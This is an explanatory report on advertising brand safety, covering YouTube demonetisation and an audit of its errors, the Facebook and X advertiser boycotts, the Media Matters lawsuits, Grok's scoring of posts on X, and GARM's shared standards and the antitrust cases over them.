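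The videos were often innocent, but Dawn's *Nestle, AT&T and others pull YouTube ads over pedophile concerns* (2019) reported that some of the comments contained timestamps that sent other users to moments when a child's body was briefly exposed. A reviewer could watch a video of a child doing gymnastics and correctly find nothing wrong with it. The comments could come days or months later, after the software had approved the ads. To catch the problem, YouTube had to keep checking what users wrote under each video and which videos it recommended together.

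YouTube already knew about predatory comments in November 2017, when it promised to turn off all comments on any video of minors where it found them. That policy depended on finding the predatory comments first, and YouTube evidently had not found enough of them.

The stricter entry rules would not have helped either, because ads ran only on videos from channels in the Partner Program at the time, and the channels involved had presumably met the threshold. Their owners had usually done nothing wrong, which made demonetisation a strange remedy. YouTube nevertheless told creators on 22 February that inappropriate comments could lead to limited or no ads, even on a video suitable for advertisers. According to *YouTube says it’s not restricting ads based on creators’ comment sections* (2019), a spokesperson then said that this was not a permanent policy change and that YouTube was not asking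 creators to police their comments.

Newcomb (2019) reported in *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments on Videos* that YouTube said on 28 February it would switch off comments on videos showing minors. It had already done so on tens of millions of videos. It planned to include older minors if their videos were at risk of attracting predators, and to let some channels keep comments if they moderated them and could show the risk was low. Digital Trends reported that YouTube had also demonetised some videos by mistake in its response, and that it expected a new comment classifier to prevent such errors.

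In *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, YouTube said that most videos of minors, including those in recent news reports, broke no rule. It said its new classifier had doubled the number of offending comments it removed. It also acknowledged that switching off comments took away a valuable way for creators to reach their audiences. The measure was blunt, since most viewers had presumably never written anything offensive, but it did not require software to identify each predator or coded remark.

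YouTube told Bergen and colleagues that advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on the videos in question over 60 days, and that it planned to refund them. At its 2018 rate of revenue, YouTube would have taken in about $1.8 billion in that time, so the videos accounted for roughly $1 in every $230,000. Like Google's estimate in 2017, the $8,000 figure covers only videos that outsiders had already identified. It is evidence that little money was involved, but weaker evidence that the abuse was rare, because a video could attract predatory comments without carrying ads.

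### What an audit of demonetisation found

YouTube didn't publish how often its software wrongly took ads off videos, so Dunna and colleagues tried to measure it from outside. From 22 July to 9 September 2020 they followed 354,884 new videos from 9,695 channels. They found many of the channels through YouTube's list of trending videos. To include more controversial material, they added channels that users had linked to on 128 Reddit forums about politics and 198 others that Reddit had banned or restricted.

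The researchers' program checked every video at least once every two hours, loading its page five times in a row and looking for the code that schedules and displays ads. If the code was missing all five times, the researchers recorded the video as having no ads. About 87% of the videos had ads throughout, and 11% never had them. Fewer than 0.5% had ads at first and then lost them, permanently or temporarily.

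YouTube may have refused ads more often than that small percentage suggests, because the software could reject a video while it was still unlisted, before the researchers could see it. The 11% would include such videos, along with any on which the creator had chosen not to run ads. Among channels found through Reddit and channels related to them, 23% of videos never had ads, compared with 7% in the group found through the trending list. Guidelines that worked as YouTube intended would produce such a gap, but it could also include many mistakes.

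Among videos whose status the researchers saw change, excluding a few that changed repeatedly, 1,726 lost their ads and 484 of those (28%) got them back. Dunna and colleagues take this as a sign of a high false-positive rate. The 484 are only about one in 650 of all acceptable videos, but by YouTube's own later judgment, more than a quarter of the videos that lost ads had been treated wrongly. This pattern is common when filters look for something rare. The true share may be higher, since some creators don't appeal and some appeals fail when they should succeed. A few videos may have regained their ads because the creator edited them, which would not make the first decision a mistake.

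Videos that got their ads back took a median of 129 hours to reach their final status, compared with 116 hours for those that lost ads permanently. Dunna and colleagues attribute the difference to the time that appeals and human review take.

### Small channels and large ones

Larger channels were less likely to lose ads and more likely to get them back. The counts by channel size give the following shares.

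| Subscribers | Videos that lost ads permanently | Videos that got ads back | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 277 | 69 | 20% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 549 | 237 | 30% |
| More than 1 million | 231 | 162 | 41% |

YouTube's policy of reviewing popular videos first probably explains part of this. The policy makes sense for YouTube, because a mistake on a popular video costs both the company and the creator more money, but a small creator can lose a larger share of their income while waiting. Large channels may also appeal more often or know the rules better, and the audit cannot separate these explanations from favouritism.

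YouTube has also openly treated creators differently according to channel size. It assigned channels with more than 100,000 subscribers a partner manager, an employee their owners could ask about a decision. At one time, a demonetised video needed at least 1,000 views in a week for a person to re-examine it, unless its channel had more than 10,000 subscribers.

Television companies had different advertising arrangements. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, YouTube demonetised a video about it by Casey Neistat, a creator with millions of followers, but ads continued to run on a monologue about the same shooting by the television host Jimmy Kimmel. Neistat suggested this was because Kimmel's network, ABC, sold its own ads on YouTube. Many creators saw the case as proof that YouTube applied its guidelines more strictly to them than to traditional media.

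Others suspected that the software penalised particular groups, and LGBTQ, Black and conservative creators have all sued YouTube over alleged bias. One creator uploaded the same video with "gay couple" in one title and "straight couple" in another, and only the first lost its ads. This suggests bias, but one pair of uploads can't prove it. Another creator uploaded one video three times, and YouTube demonetised it twice and approved it once. Dunna and colleagues found higher rates of demonetisation for some topics. Copyright violations and other ordinary causes explained many of these cases, but the researchers could not explain several others.

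Creators would need data that YouTube holds to test their suspicions properly. Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (2022) report in *Give everybody ... a little bit more equity* that creators wanted statistics on demonetisation and its errors, and more control over their content and advertising.

Dunna's team also studied how losing ads on a video affected a channel, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at affected channels with the change at others over the same period. After demonetisation, growth in views was 11.8 percentage points lower on average, and 30.3 points lower for channels with 100,000 to 1 million subscribers. On the average estimate, a channel whose views would otherwise have grown by 20% would have grown by about 8%.

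Losing ads does not in itself drive viewers away, but YouTube may have recommended the demonetised channels less, or discouraged creators may have uploaded less. A controversial video may also have both triggered the demonetisation and put viewers off. The design rules this out only if the two groups of channels would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The 2018 threshold offers a cleaner comparison, because channels with 990 and 1,010 subscribers were probably much alike except that only the larger ones could earn money.

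### The case for the rules

YouTube's best argument for strict rules is that one uploader can cost all the others money. An advertiser that leaves over an extremist video also stops bidding on cookery lessons and music, whose makers did nothing wrong. Excluding channels YouTube knows little about protects everyone else's income. By YouTube's own figures, advertisers lost little reach, since the channels that stayed in the programme in 2018 provided more than 95% of it.

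Those figures support the rule financially. A channel that earned $2.50 a month was not supporting anyone, and giving up less than 5% of advertiser reach is a small loss for having far fewer channels to check. But some small creators lost a reason to continue. One transgender creator worried that small channels from marginalised communities would feel pressure to make more mainstream videos to qualify.

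The thresholds' effect on brand safety is harder to judge, because YouTube reported how little the excluded channels earned but not what share of bad ad placements had been on them. If that share was also below 5%, the rule would have done little for advertisers beyond freeing reviewers to look at other channels. The scandals over children's videos and Logan Paul suggest that many of the placements most likely to attract press coverage were on popular channels, although journalists also find popular videos more easily.

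### The rules in 2026

By 2026 the Partner Program had more than 3 million creators. A lower tier, open to channels with 500 subscribers, gives access to tools such as payments from fans. The requirements for a share of ad revenue are higher, and YouTube will raise them again for new applicants from 1 February 2027.

| In force from | Minimum audience for ad revenue | Main reason YouTube gave |
|---|---|---|
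| April 2017 | 10,000 lifetime views | Stopping people who copied others' videos |
| January 2018 | 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in 12 months | Keeping out spammers, impersonators and other bad actors |
| February 2027, new applicants | 8,000 hours in 12 months, or 20 million views of Shorts in 90 days | Keeping pace with YouTube's growth |

In 2026, 10 million views in 90 days of Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, could replace the 4,000 hours. YouTube says the current thresholds help it make a better-informed decision about whether a channel follows its policies. It reviews each channel that applies and continues to check those it accepts. When it announced the 2027 increase, however, YouTube described it as a way to reward active creators and pay for new incentives, and didn't mention brand safety. Existing members will keep their place but will need 10 million Shorts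 views in 90 days to share in revenue from Shorts.

The three grades of content that Google promised YouTube advertisers in January 2018 now apply well beyond YouTube. On 1 October 2026 they replaced the old sensitive categories in Display & Video 360, a change that also covered television apps and audio. Google did not publish a list matching the old categories, such as gambling, to the ten content themes. Rijo argues that a company with a contractual ban on one kind of content may therefore have to block more or less than its contract requires.

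Google says the change gives advertisers the same machine-learning protection everywhere, which is convenient for a company that buys video, television and audio advertising together. But outside checks have not expanded at the same pace. The accreditation for Google's three grades covers YouTube on computers and phones, but not on television screens. Advertisers buying audio cannot use an outside brand safety vendor within the platform, so they have to rely on Google's own classification.

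## Boycotts of Facebook and X: what withdrawing money achieved

Advertisers that don't trust a platform's own checks can stop buying ads there. A boycott is a crude form of control, since advertisers give up every good placement to avoid a few bad ones, but it doesn't require any data from the platform. The 2017 boycott got Google to let outside companies monitor ads on YouTube within weeks. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook, and from late 2022 many large advertisers left Twitter, later renamed X, after Elon Musk bought it. Facebook probably lost little revenue but changed several of its content rules. X's advertising revenue fell by more than half, and its main concessions to advertisers were new tools for controlling their ads.

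### What a boycott costs each side

A platform's loss depends on the boycotters' share of its revenue (*s*), the fraction of the period they stay away (*t*), and how much of the missing revenue other bidders replace (*r*):

$$\text{share of revenue lost} = s \times t \times (1 - r)$$

Facebook's 100 largest advertisers provided about 6% of its revenue in 2020. If all 100 had left for one month and no one else had bought the space, Facebook would have lost about 2% of that quarter's revenue, or about 0.4% if other bidders had replaced 80% of the money. A platform that relied on its 100 largest advertisers for 60% of its revenue would lose ten times as large a share, and probably more, because fewer bidders would remain to take their place.

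Boycotters also lose sales, especially if they have no good alternative for advertising. A soft drinks company that wants as many people as possible to see its name can move its budget to television. A small online shop that finds most of its customers through Facebook may have nowhere comparable to advertise, so it is less likely to join a boycott or stay in one for long. Most of Facebook's revenue came from small and medium-sized companies, so the advertisers that could leave most easily provided little of it.

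A boycott that costs a platform a lot of money may still fail if the company doesn't know what would end it. Google could meet a demand to allow outside monitoring by a certain date, and anyone could check whether it had. If advertisers demand that a platform do more about hate speech, the two sides can argue indefinitely about how much is enough.

### Facebook, July 2020

The Facebook boycott was mainly a protest against the company's moderation policy. In June 2020 Facebook refused to remove a post by President Donald Trump that included the words "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, thought Facebook was doing too little about hate speech and asked for a meeting, but the company turned him down. His organisation then joined the NAACP, Color of Change and other advocacy groups in a campaign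 called Stop Hate for Profit. On 17 June they took out a full-page newspaper ad and asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook and Instagram during July.

The North Face and REI joined two days later, and Verizon, Unilever and Coca-Cola followed within ten days. Unilever, which had stayed on YouTube in 2017, stopped its US ads on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year.

A company could join the Facebook boycott without ever having found its own ad beside a hateful post. Its complaint was about funding, but the money went to Facebook, not to the people who wrote the posts. Keyword blocking and verification vendors can't resolve that complaint, because an advertiser whose ads never appear beside hateful posts is still paying Facebook.

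Facebook made its first concessions before July. Its share price fell 8.3% on 26 June, the day Unilever joined the boycott. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the same day that the company would put warning labels on posts like Trump's and ban certain ads and misinformation about voting. On 30 June it removed groups and users linked to the anti-government Boogaloo movement. The boycott's organisers met Zuckerberg on 7 July and left dissatisfied, complaining that Facebook had offered no dates or detailed plans.

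Larger changes came after the month ended. In August Facebook began removing 1,500 pages and groups that discussed violence and promoted QAnon, a conspiracy theory, and in October it extended the ban to all QAnon content. On 12 October it banned Holocaust denial. News reports named the boycott among the pressures behind that decision, but a presidential election three weeks away gave Facebook other reasons to act.

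Lost sales can't easily explain the fall in the share price, which wiped out far more value than 2% of one quarter's revenue. Investors may have feared that the boycott would spread or last much longer, or they may have been reacting to other news. The cost to the boycotters is also uncertain. Many companies had already cut their marketing budgets because of the pandemic, so some could join the protest by withholding money they wouldn't have spent anyway.

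The technology journalist Casey Newton objected that the boycotting companies were behaving as if Facebook had no ban on hate speech. He thought they should have focused on its monopoly power. The revenue figures support his second point, since a protest by famous brands did not give smaller advertisers an alternative to Facebook.

### Advertisers leave Twitter

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October 2022. The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk's advertising boycott lawsuit against X's former sponsors* attributes advertisers' departures to his decisions to reinstate suspended accounts, relax moderation and disband safety teams, and to his own public conduct. The companies had no common departure date or list of demands, although X later sued some of them, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott.

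X tried to win advertisers back with better controls, but these did not always work. In August 2023, ads for several organisations ran on a pro-Nazi account, including ads for NCTA, a trade association for internet and television companies. NCTA told Fortune (2023) that it had paid for precautions including blocked words and restricted placement. It paused its advertising, and X suspended the pro-Nazi account.

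### What "beside" means in a personal feed

A vendor can score a newspaper article in advance because every reader sees much the same text, but X's home timeline is different for every user. Software chooses the posts, orders them and inserts ads between them, and the order can change with each refresh. The same Disney ad may therefore appear next to a holiday photograph for one user and under a swastika for another.

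Verification vendors score posts, then check which ones appeared directly above and below each ad. Under this narrow definition of "adjacent", a hateful post two places above the ad doesn't count, even though the user may have scrolled past it a second earlier.

Unlike a newspaper page, a feed can keep an ad away from an unsuitable post without losing the sale, because the software can place the ad between two other posts. X reported in *3rd-Party Brand Safety Measurement Is Now Live* that a typical advertiser excluded about 100 words, which required it to move fewer than one in 1,000 impressions. The share affected was far higher in the Reuters test of keyword lists, though news stories contain more of the words that advertisers block.

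An account's profile page is more like an ordinary web page, because its visitors all see posts from the same account. At first, X's keyword controls and the vendors' reports covered only the home timeline, so they would have missed a placement like the one on the pro-Nazi account. Integral Ad Science (IAS) began measuring ads on profiles in January 2026, according to PPC Land.

### The Media Matters report

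In November 2023, Media Matters for America, a left-leaning watchdog, published a report showing ads for companies such as Apple, IBM and Disney beside hateful posts on X, according to NBC Boston's *Elon Musk's X can proceed to trial in case against Media Matters*. X says the report led some companies to stop or pause their spending.

X disputes how Media Matters obtained the images. In its complaint, quoted in Wccftech's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk's X Against Media Matters*, X says Media Matters hand-picked an unrepresentative feed, then scrolled and refreshed it until the pairings appeared, generating 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as an average user sees.

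If that description is accurate, the images don't show how often such pairings occurred. For example, if an average user saw 20 ads an hour and one ad in 10,000 appeared beside neo-Nazi content, the user would encounter such a pairing once every 500 hours. A researcher who saw 14 times as many ads would need about 36 hours to find one in an ordinary feed. In a feed full of extremist accounts, where perhaps one ad in 20 appeared beside such content, the researcher would need about four minutes.

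The images could still show that X's software would place a large company's ad beside a neo-Nazi post. Someone who actually follows extremist accounts would have a feed like that without trying to create one. The Times's 2017 investigation could likewise show that ads appeared beside extremist content, but not how often. Only X has the records needed to count the pairings on its platform, so outsiders can't settle how frequent they were.

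### The lawsuits over the report

Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued Media Matters that November. Scarcella's *Media Matters must face X's lawsuit over report about ads* reports that X accuses Media Matters of having "knowingly and maliciously fabricated" the images. Law & Crime's *'Sufficient allegations'* describes the claims as business disparagement and tortious interference, which means wrongly disrupting someone's business relationships. Media Matters argued that it could not be liable for reporting truthfully.

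In August 2024, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, refused to dismiss X's lawsuit against Media Matters. The ruling did not decide whether X's allegations were true. O'Connor also held that X could sue in Texas because Media Matters had targeted companies based there, including AT&T (Fortune, 2024).

The court had scheduled the trial for April 2025, but more than a year later the parties were still fighting over evidence and no trial had tested whether the report was misleading. In July 2025 an appeals court told the Texas court to reconsider moving the case to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid* (2025). The case was still in Texas in April 2026, when a judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its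 Employee Lists* (2026). On 23 July a judge ordered X to hand over formerly public posts that it had deleted, but not posts that users had deleted, according to Mealey's' *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, also investigated Media Matters. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan granted a preliminary injunction after finding that "retaliatory animus" had motivated the investigation, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). That case was also unfinished in February 2026, when civil liberties groups filed a brief supporting Media Matters, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

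In *X Corp's lawsuit and Texas's investigation into Media Matters for America*, the free-speech group FIRE called X's suit a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to burden a critic with legal costs. X would answer that a misleading report drove customers away. Whoever is right, the litigation makes investigating ad placements more expensive, and companies rarely leave a platform over placements that nobody has made public.

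### How safe the vendors said X was

From late October 2023 until March 2024, DoubleVerify displayed a brand safety score for X that was much too low. DoubleVerify said that its underlying data was correct and that only the display was wrong, according to AllSides' *X platform's brand safety score for advertisers hurt by error* (2024). X says the low score discouraged advertisers. The error began shortly before the Media Matters report and continued for months afterward, so their effects are hard to separate.

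X reported that tests by the vendors DoubleVerify and IAS had found more than 99% of measured impressions beside content that met the industry's brand safety floor, which lists content categories unfit for any advertising. In 2026 X claimed averages above 99.99% for brand safety and above 97% for brand suitability.

For a campaign of 25 million impressions, a safety rate of 99% would mean 250,000 bad placements, and a rate of 99.99% would mean 2,500. Google's narrower estimate for YouTube in 2017 would have meant 250. A suitability rate of 97% would leave 750,000 impressions beside content the advertiser had wanted to avoid.

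A high average safety rate is also compatible with what Media Matters found, because most people don't follow neo-Nazis and their feeds dominate the average. If one user in 10,000 saw half their ads beside extremist posts and nobody else saw any there, the overall rate would be 99.995%, assuming everyone saw the same number of ads.

### Grok scores the posts

X now uses Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, to decide which posts are fit for ads. xAI took over X in March 2025. In March 2026 Adweek obtained X's *Brand Suitability Playbook*, a sales document for advertisers. PPC Land reports that Grok scores posts before an ad appears next to them. Ads on profiles run only where Grok has vetted the whole profile, and ads among replies run only under posts it has reviewed.

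A language model could in principle improve on a list of blocked words by distinguishing a racial slur from a discussion of one. But X's published averages don't show how much Grok has helped, because earlier tests had already found a safety rate of "more than 99%", which could have meant 99.1% or 99.99%. The averages also don't measure how many harmless posts Grok rejects, though these mistakes matter less in a feed, where the ad can appear elsewhere.

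Advertisers on X can still set their own exclusions. By 2026 they could exclude up to 4,000 words, up from an earlier limit of 1,000, and 2,000 accounts. X recommends its "limited" sensitivity setting for every campaign, but the default is the less protective "standard" setting.

X sells the ads and owns the software that approves the posts, so it has a reason to be lenient. IAS and DoubleVerify can check placements after the ads have run, but screening by outside companies before an ad runs is much more limited. IAS offers it only for vertical video in the United States.

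Grok's failures have made this arrangement harder to sell to advertisers. In December 2025 it generated prohibited images involving minors, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation the next month. The incident gives advertisers a reason to doubt xAI's safeguards, but it doesn't prove that Grok scores posts badly, since generating an image is a different task from classifying a post.

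### How many advertisers came back

Monique Pintarelli, xAI's head of advertising, said in January 2026 that 97 of the top 100 advertisers had returned to X. She added that some were spending at least as much as before the acquisition, and that spending by large US clients had grown by over 40% in 2025. IBM, Disney and Apple were among the companies that had left and come back.

Judging by revenue, the recovery appears much weaker. X sold $1.8 billion of ads in 2025, according to Social Media Today's summary of a filing by X's parent company, SpaceX. Twitter's total revenue in 2022 was $4.4 billion, about 90% of it from ads, so ad revenue had fallen by roughly 55% by 2025. Semafor, citing the same filing, reported that ad revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 alone.

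X's ad revenue was still falling year over year in 2026. *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (Kirkland, 2026, MediaPost) reports $367 million for the second quarter, up from $343 million in the first but down from about $450 million a year earlier. Revenue was $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022, before Musk took over.

Other published estimates differ from the filing, which is the best evidence because it comes from the company's own accounts. The research company Emarketer put X's ad revenue at $2.43 billion in 2021 and $1.25 billion in 2025. Twitter earned $1.08 billion in one quarter of 2022, so Emarketer's figures probably cover only part of the business, perhaps the United States. The Next Web reported growth to $2.9 billion in 2025, well above the filing's figure for ads.

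Pintarelli's claim can be true even with revenue this low, because an advertiser that spends $1,000 counts as having returned. A client that cut its budget from $10 million to $1 million and then increased it by 40% would spend only $1.4 million. A boycott also lowers the price of ad space, which may have tempted some companies back.

The boycott probably didn't cause the whole decline. X also seems to have become less active, which would leave it with less advertising space to sell. Its users wrote about 350 million posts a day according to the 2026 filing, compared with the 500 million that X reported in 2023, though the two counts may use different definitions.

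PPC Land reports that in January 2026 the consultant Jonathan D'Souza-Rauto found that some companies that had decided to avoid X were still buying ads on it through Google. X had opened many of its ad auctions to automated buyers, and Google Ads was the main one. Ads could reach X through Performance Max campaigns and through settings that extend a campaign to Google's search and video partners. To boycott X completely, an advertiser also had to check where its other suppliers were placing its ads.

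### Why the larger loss brought fewer concessions

| | Facebook, 2020 | X, from late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Facebook's refusal to remove a post by Trump, and wider anger over hate speech | Musk's takeover and looser moderation, then reports of ads beside extremist posts |
| Demand | Stronger action against hate speech | No common demand |
| Duration | One month for the organised campaign, longer for some companies | Years for some companies, with gradual and partial returns |
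| Cost to the platform | At most 2% of a quarter's revenue if all 100 of the largest advertisers had left for July | Ad revenue about 55% lower in 2025 than in 2022, for several reasons |
| What changed | Warning labels, and bans on QAnon content and Holocaust denial | More controls for advertisers, outside measurement and scoring by Grok |

Facebook was publicly traded, so its share price could fall within a day if investors expected a boycott to reduce its revenue. X had no public share price because Musk had taken Twitter private. He could also afford to accept losses for years in defence of rules he believed in, and he publicly swore at the advertisers who left (TechSpot, *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott*, 2026).

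What a boycott could achieve also depended on what advertisers and critics objected to. Facebook could ban Holocaust denial without changing who ran the company or how it made money. Many of X's critics objected to Musk's approach to moderation, and he had bought the site partly to change how it was moderated. Better placement tools could satisfy an advertiser worried about screenshots of its ads beside offensive posts, but not one that objected to funding the platform at all.

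X is now trying to attract more small businesses, partly by using Grok to automate their campaigns. Shamsul Chowdhury of the agency Jellyfish told Digiday that this made advertising on X more interesting but not necessarily more appealing, partly because of continuing brand safety concerns. If X does attract more small businesses, its revenue will be spread across more advertisers, as Facebook's was in 2020, and it will lose less the next time large brands leave.

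## Common industry standards and the antitrust cases against them

Keeping ads away from harmful content requires a definition of "harmful". From 2018 the largest advertising agencies wrote one together, and platforms and verification vendors built products around it. The US government later accused the agencies of breaking antitrust law. No court has tried those accusations, but by late 2026 all of the agencies were under orders that limit how they choose where ads run.

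### Why the agencies wanted one definition

Six groups dominated ad buying for large companies: WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, Interpublic (IPG), Dentsu and Havas. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against three of them, the six handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings in 2023, or 52%. Each had its own vocabulary for harmful content, so a platform could face six different sets of demands.

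A shared definition also makes safety figures comparable. X's claim that more than 99% of its measured impressions met the industry's minimum safety standard would mean little if every agency used a different standard.

The agencies may have had a commercial reason too. An agency that refuses a lot of content has less ad space to choose from and may pay more for it, so a client might leave for a rival with looser rules. If all six refuse the same content, none of them risks losing clients to the others this way.

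In April 2018 the six groups formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau (APB) inside their trade association, the American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As). A 4As vice-president said publicly that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". The FTC quoted this remark against the groups eight years later.

The APB met at least weekly, and in September 2018 it published two documents. The Brand Safety Floor listed content "not appropriate for any advertising support". The Brand Suitability Framework sorted other content in the same categories into low, medium and high risk, and let each advertiser choose how much risk to accept.

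The agencies could refuse to buy ads on a platform, but they could not make it sort its content their way. In 2019 a member from GroupM, WPP's media-buying business, compared the APB to "a police force, but with no laws to apply". The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which represents the companies that pay for ads, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) that June, after a gunman livestreamed a mosque shooting in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. All six agency groups joined at the start, and GARM also admitted companies that did not buy advertising.

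In November 2019 the APB asked GARM to get platforms and publishers to promise "absolute protection" from content below the floor. GARM published its own floor and framework in September 2020, with 11 categories that closely followed the agencies' version.

### One category, from the floor to low risk

GARM's categories included online piracy, explicit sexual content and "debated sensitive social issues". Rijo describes three risk tiers that apply to every category, and the FTC quotes an early wording of the floor for debated issues. The table applies these standards to immigration, using invented examples.

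| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Harmful or irresponsible treatment that demeans a group or incites conflict | A video urging viewers to attack a refugee hostel |
| High risk | Glamorised or gratuitous depictions | A compilation of fights between rival protesters, set to music |
| Medium risk | Dramatic depictions in entertainment, breaking news and opinion | A columnist's argument for tighter borders |
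| Low risk | Educational or scientific treatment and news features | A guide to how asylum applications work |

A bank that accepts only low risk could advertise beside the asylum guide but not the column. A magazine selling subscriptions might accept all three risk tiers. Neither could advertise on the video if its agency observed the brand safety floor.

A column that argues for tighter borders in insulting terms is hard to classify. One reader would call it opinion, which is medium risk, while another would call it irresponsible and demeaning, which puts it below the floor. If the column is rated medium risk, the publisher loses some advertisers, but if it falls below the floor, the publisher loses every advertiser whose agency follows the standard. Piracy is easier to judge because a reviewer can check whether a site has the right to show a film, whereas there is no similar check for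 whether a column is "irresponsible".

A shared list of categories also doesn't ensure that verification vendors rate articles the same way. They disagreed about most of the news articles that at least one of them had flagged in a shared category.

GARM's grid nevertheless spread, because other companies built it into their products. DoubleVerify began selling suitability tiers in July 2021, with 13 categories and 89 settings. In March 2023 Meta launched a filter for the Facebook and Instagram feeds. Its middle setting excluded GARM's high-risk content, and its strictest setting also excluded medium-risk content. GARM's standards were formally voluntary, as the WFA has repeatedly said, but an advertiser that chose Meta's middle setting was using GARM's definitions whether or not it knew about GARM.

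### "Misinformation" joins the floor

The first versions of the floor had no category for false information. In June 2020 GARM's head proposed to "eliminate disinformation via exclusion lists" as the first step in a plan for advertising in news. An executive at the agency GroupM called the category "complicated and important" and asked to postpone it, and an executive at another agency, Publicis, reported "a ton of back and forth discussion". GARM added misinformation to the floor as a twelfth category in June 2022.

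The FTC cites these emails as evidence that rivals were negotiating a joint position. They also show that the agencies found the category hard to define. A reviewer can often recognise pornography or gore by looking at the page, but has to know the facts to recognise a false report.

Some agencies relied on outside ratings of whole sites instead. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, sells advertisers lists of sites it considers untrustworthy. In early 2022, in exchanges organised by GARM, IPG told its rivals that it was using NewsGuard to avoid any news source that "scores red (fail)". Publicis said its clients could apply NewsGuard's ratings through its global exclusion list. Rating whole sites is practical, but a site with a low score can lose ads on its accurate articles too.

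The most damaging evidence concerns Breitbart, the right-wing American news site. In November 2021 GARM's head suggested extending the definition to "willfully misleading" content, and told a GroupM executive that Breitbart's selective use of facts had come up as an example. GARM adopted the change. The FTC alleges that GARM's head wanted to deny Breitbart advertising. Breitbart may have been only a test of the definition, as examples often are, but if GARM wrote the standard with one political site in mind, it would be hard to defend as neutral.

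The FTC also alleges that conservative publishers' sales of ad space fell dramatically at about the same time. Its complaint gives no figures. The agencies' agreement was not the only possible cause, because campaigners had separately persuaded 820 brands to exclude Breitbart.

### The House report and the end of GARM

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee began investigating GARM in 2023. On 10 July 2024 its staff published an interim report, *GARM's Harm*, which concluded that GARM's coordination was "likely illegal under the antitrust laws".

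The staff's evidence included a survey that GARM ran among its members around the time Elon Musk bought Twitter. More than 80% of ad buyers considered the change of owner a serious issue, and more than 70% expected it to harm Twitter. The staff argued that such information would give advertisers "the confidence to pull advertising campaigns without losing out to their competitors" (quoted in Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

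That effect is plausible, since a company is less afraid to leave a platform when it expects its rivals to leave too. But a survey is not an agreement, because each advertiser could read the results and still decide for itself. Musk's changes to moderation had also given all of them the same reason to leave.

On 6 August 2024, X filed a lawsuit accusing the WFA, GARM and several large advertisers of organising a boycott that had cost it billions of dollars. It alleged that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on Twitter in late 2022. Two days later, the WFA told its members that GARM would close. GARM had only two full-time employees, and Stephan Loerke, the WFA's chief executive, said GARM's resources were limited. GARM closed before any court had considered whether it had done anything wrong.

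### Why a judge dismissed X's suit

On 26 March 2026 Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Dallas, dismissed the case because X had not shown an "antitrust injury". A private company that sues under US antitrust law must show that its loss came from reduced competition, the harm the law exists to prevent.

In a typical illegal boycott, three bakeries might threaten to stop buying from a flour mill unless it refuses to supply a fourth. If the mill gives in, the fourth bakery may close, leaving people with fewer places to buy bread. If the three bakeries instead simply stop buying from the mill, it loses money but can still sell to everyone else, and no bakery has lost its supplier.

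Boyle saw X's position as similar to the mill's in the second case. She wrote that X's customers had "collectively chose[n] X's competitors over X", a line quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for the food company Tyson. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* gives her two main reasons. First, X had not alleged that the boycott was meant to help one of its rivals take over the market. X said Pinterest had benefited, but not that advertisers had agreed to buy from Pinterest instead. Second, X had not alleged that the boycotters tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X.

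Boyle assumed for this purpose that X's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the advertisers had acted together. Scarcella reports in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* that they denied it, telling the court that each had independently chosen other platforms because of concerns about brand safety under Musk. Boyle ruled that X could not amend and refile its claims against the WFA and the US companies. She dismissed the claims against Ørsted and some foreign parts of other companies for lack of jurisdiction, which left X free to bring them in another court.

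X appealed in April, and some antitrust specialists think Boyle's test was too narrow. John Yun, a law professor, argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026) that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a supplier, the harm falls directly on that supplier. In the bakery example, the three bakeries might jointly refuse to buy from the mill until it cuts its prices. The loss of competition among its buyers would then harm the mill, even though no fourth bakery is involved.

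Whether this argument fits X depends on whether the advertisers bargained as a group, jointly withholding money to make X change its moderation, or each left because it disliked the new moderation. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* describes a brief that supports neither side and asks the appeals court to treat whether a plaintiff suffered the right kind of harm as a separate question from whether the defendants broke the law.

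X and the WFA settled on 29 July 2026, even though X had lost in the trial court. According to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026), the WFA agreed not to revive GARM or set up anything similar.

Boyle also dismissed a similar suit by Rumble, a video platform that hosts Donald Trump's Truth Social network. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* explains that she found the case had nothing to do with Texas and that she did not rule on the merits. Her decision therefore offers little guidance on advertising standards.

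### The FTC's case against the agencies

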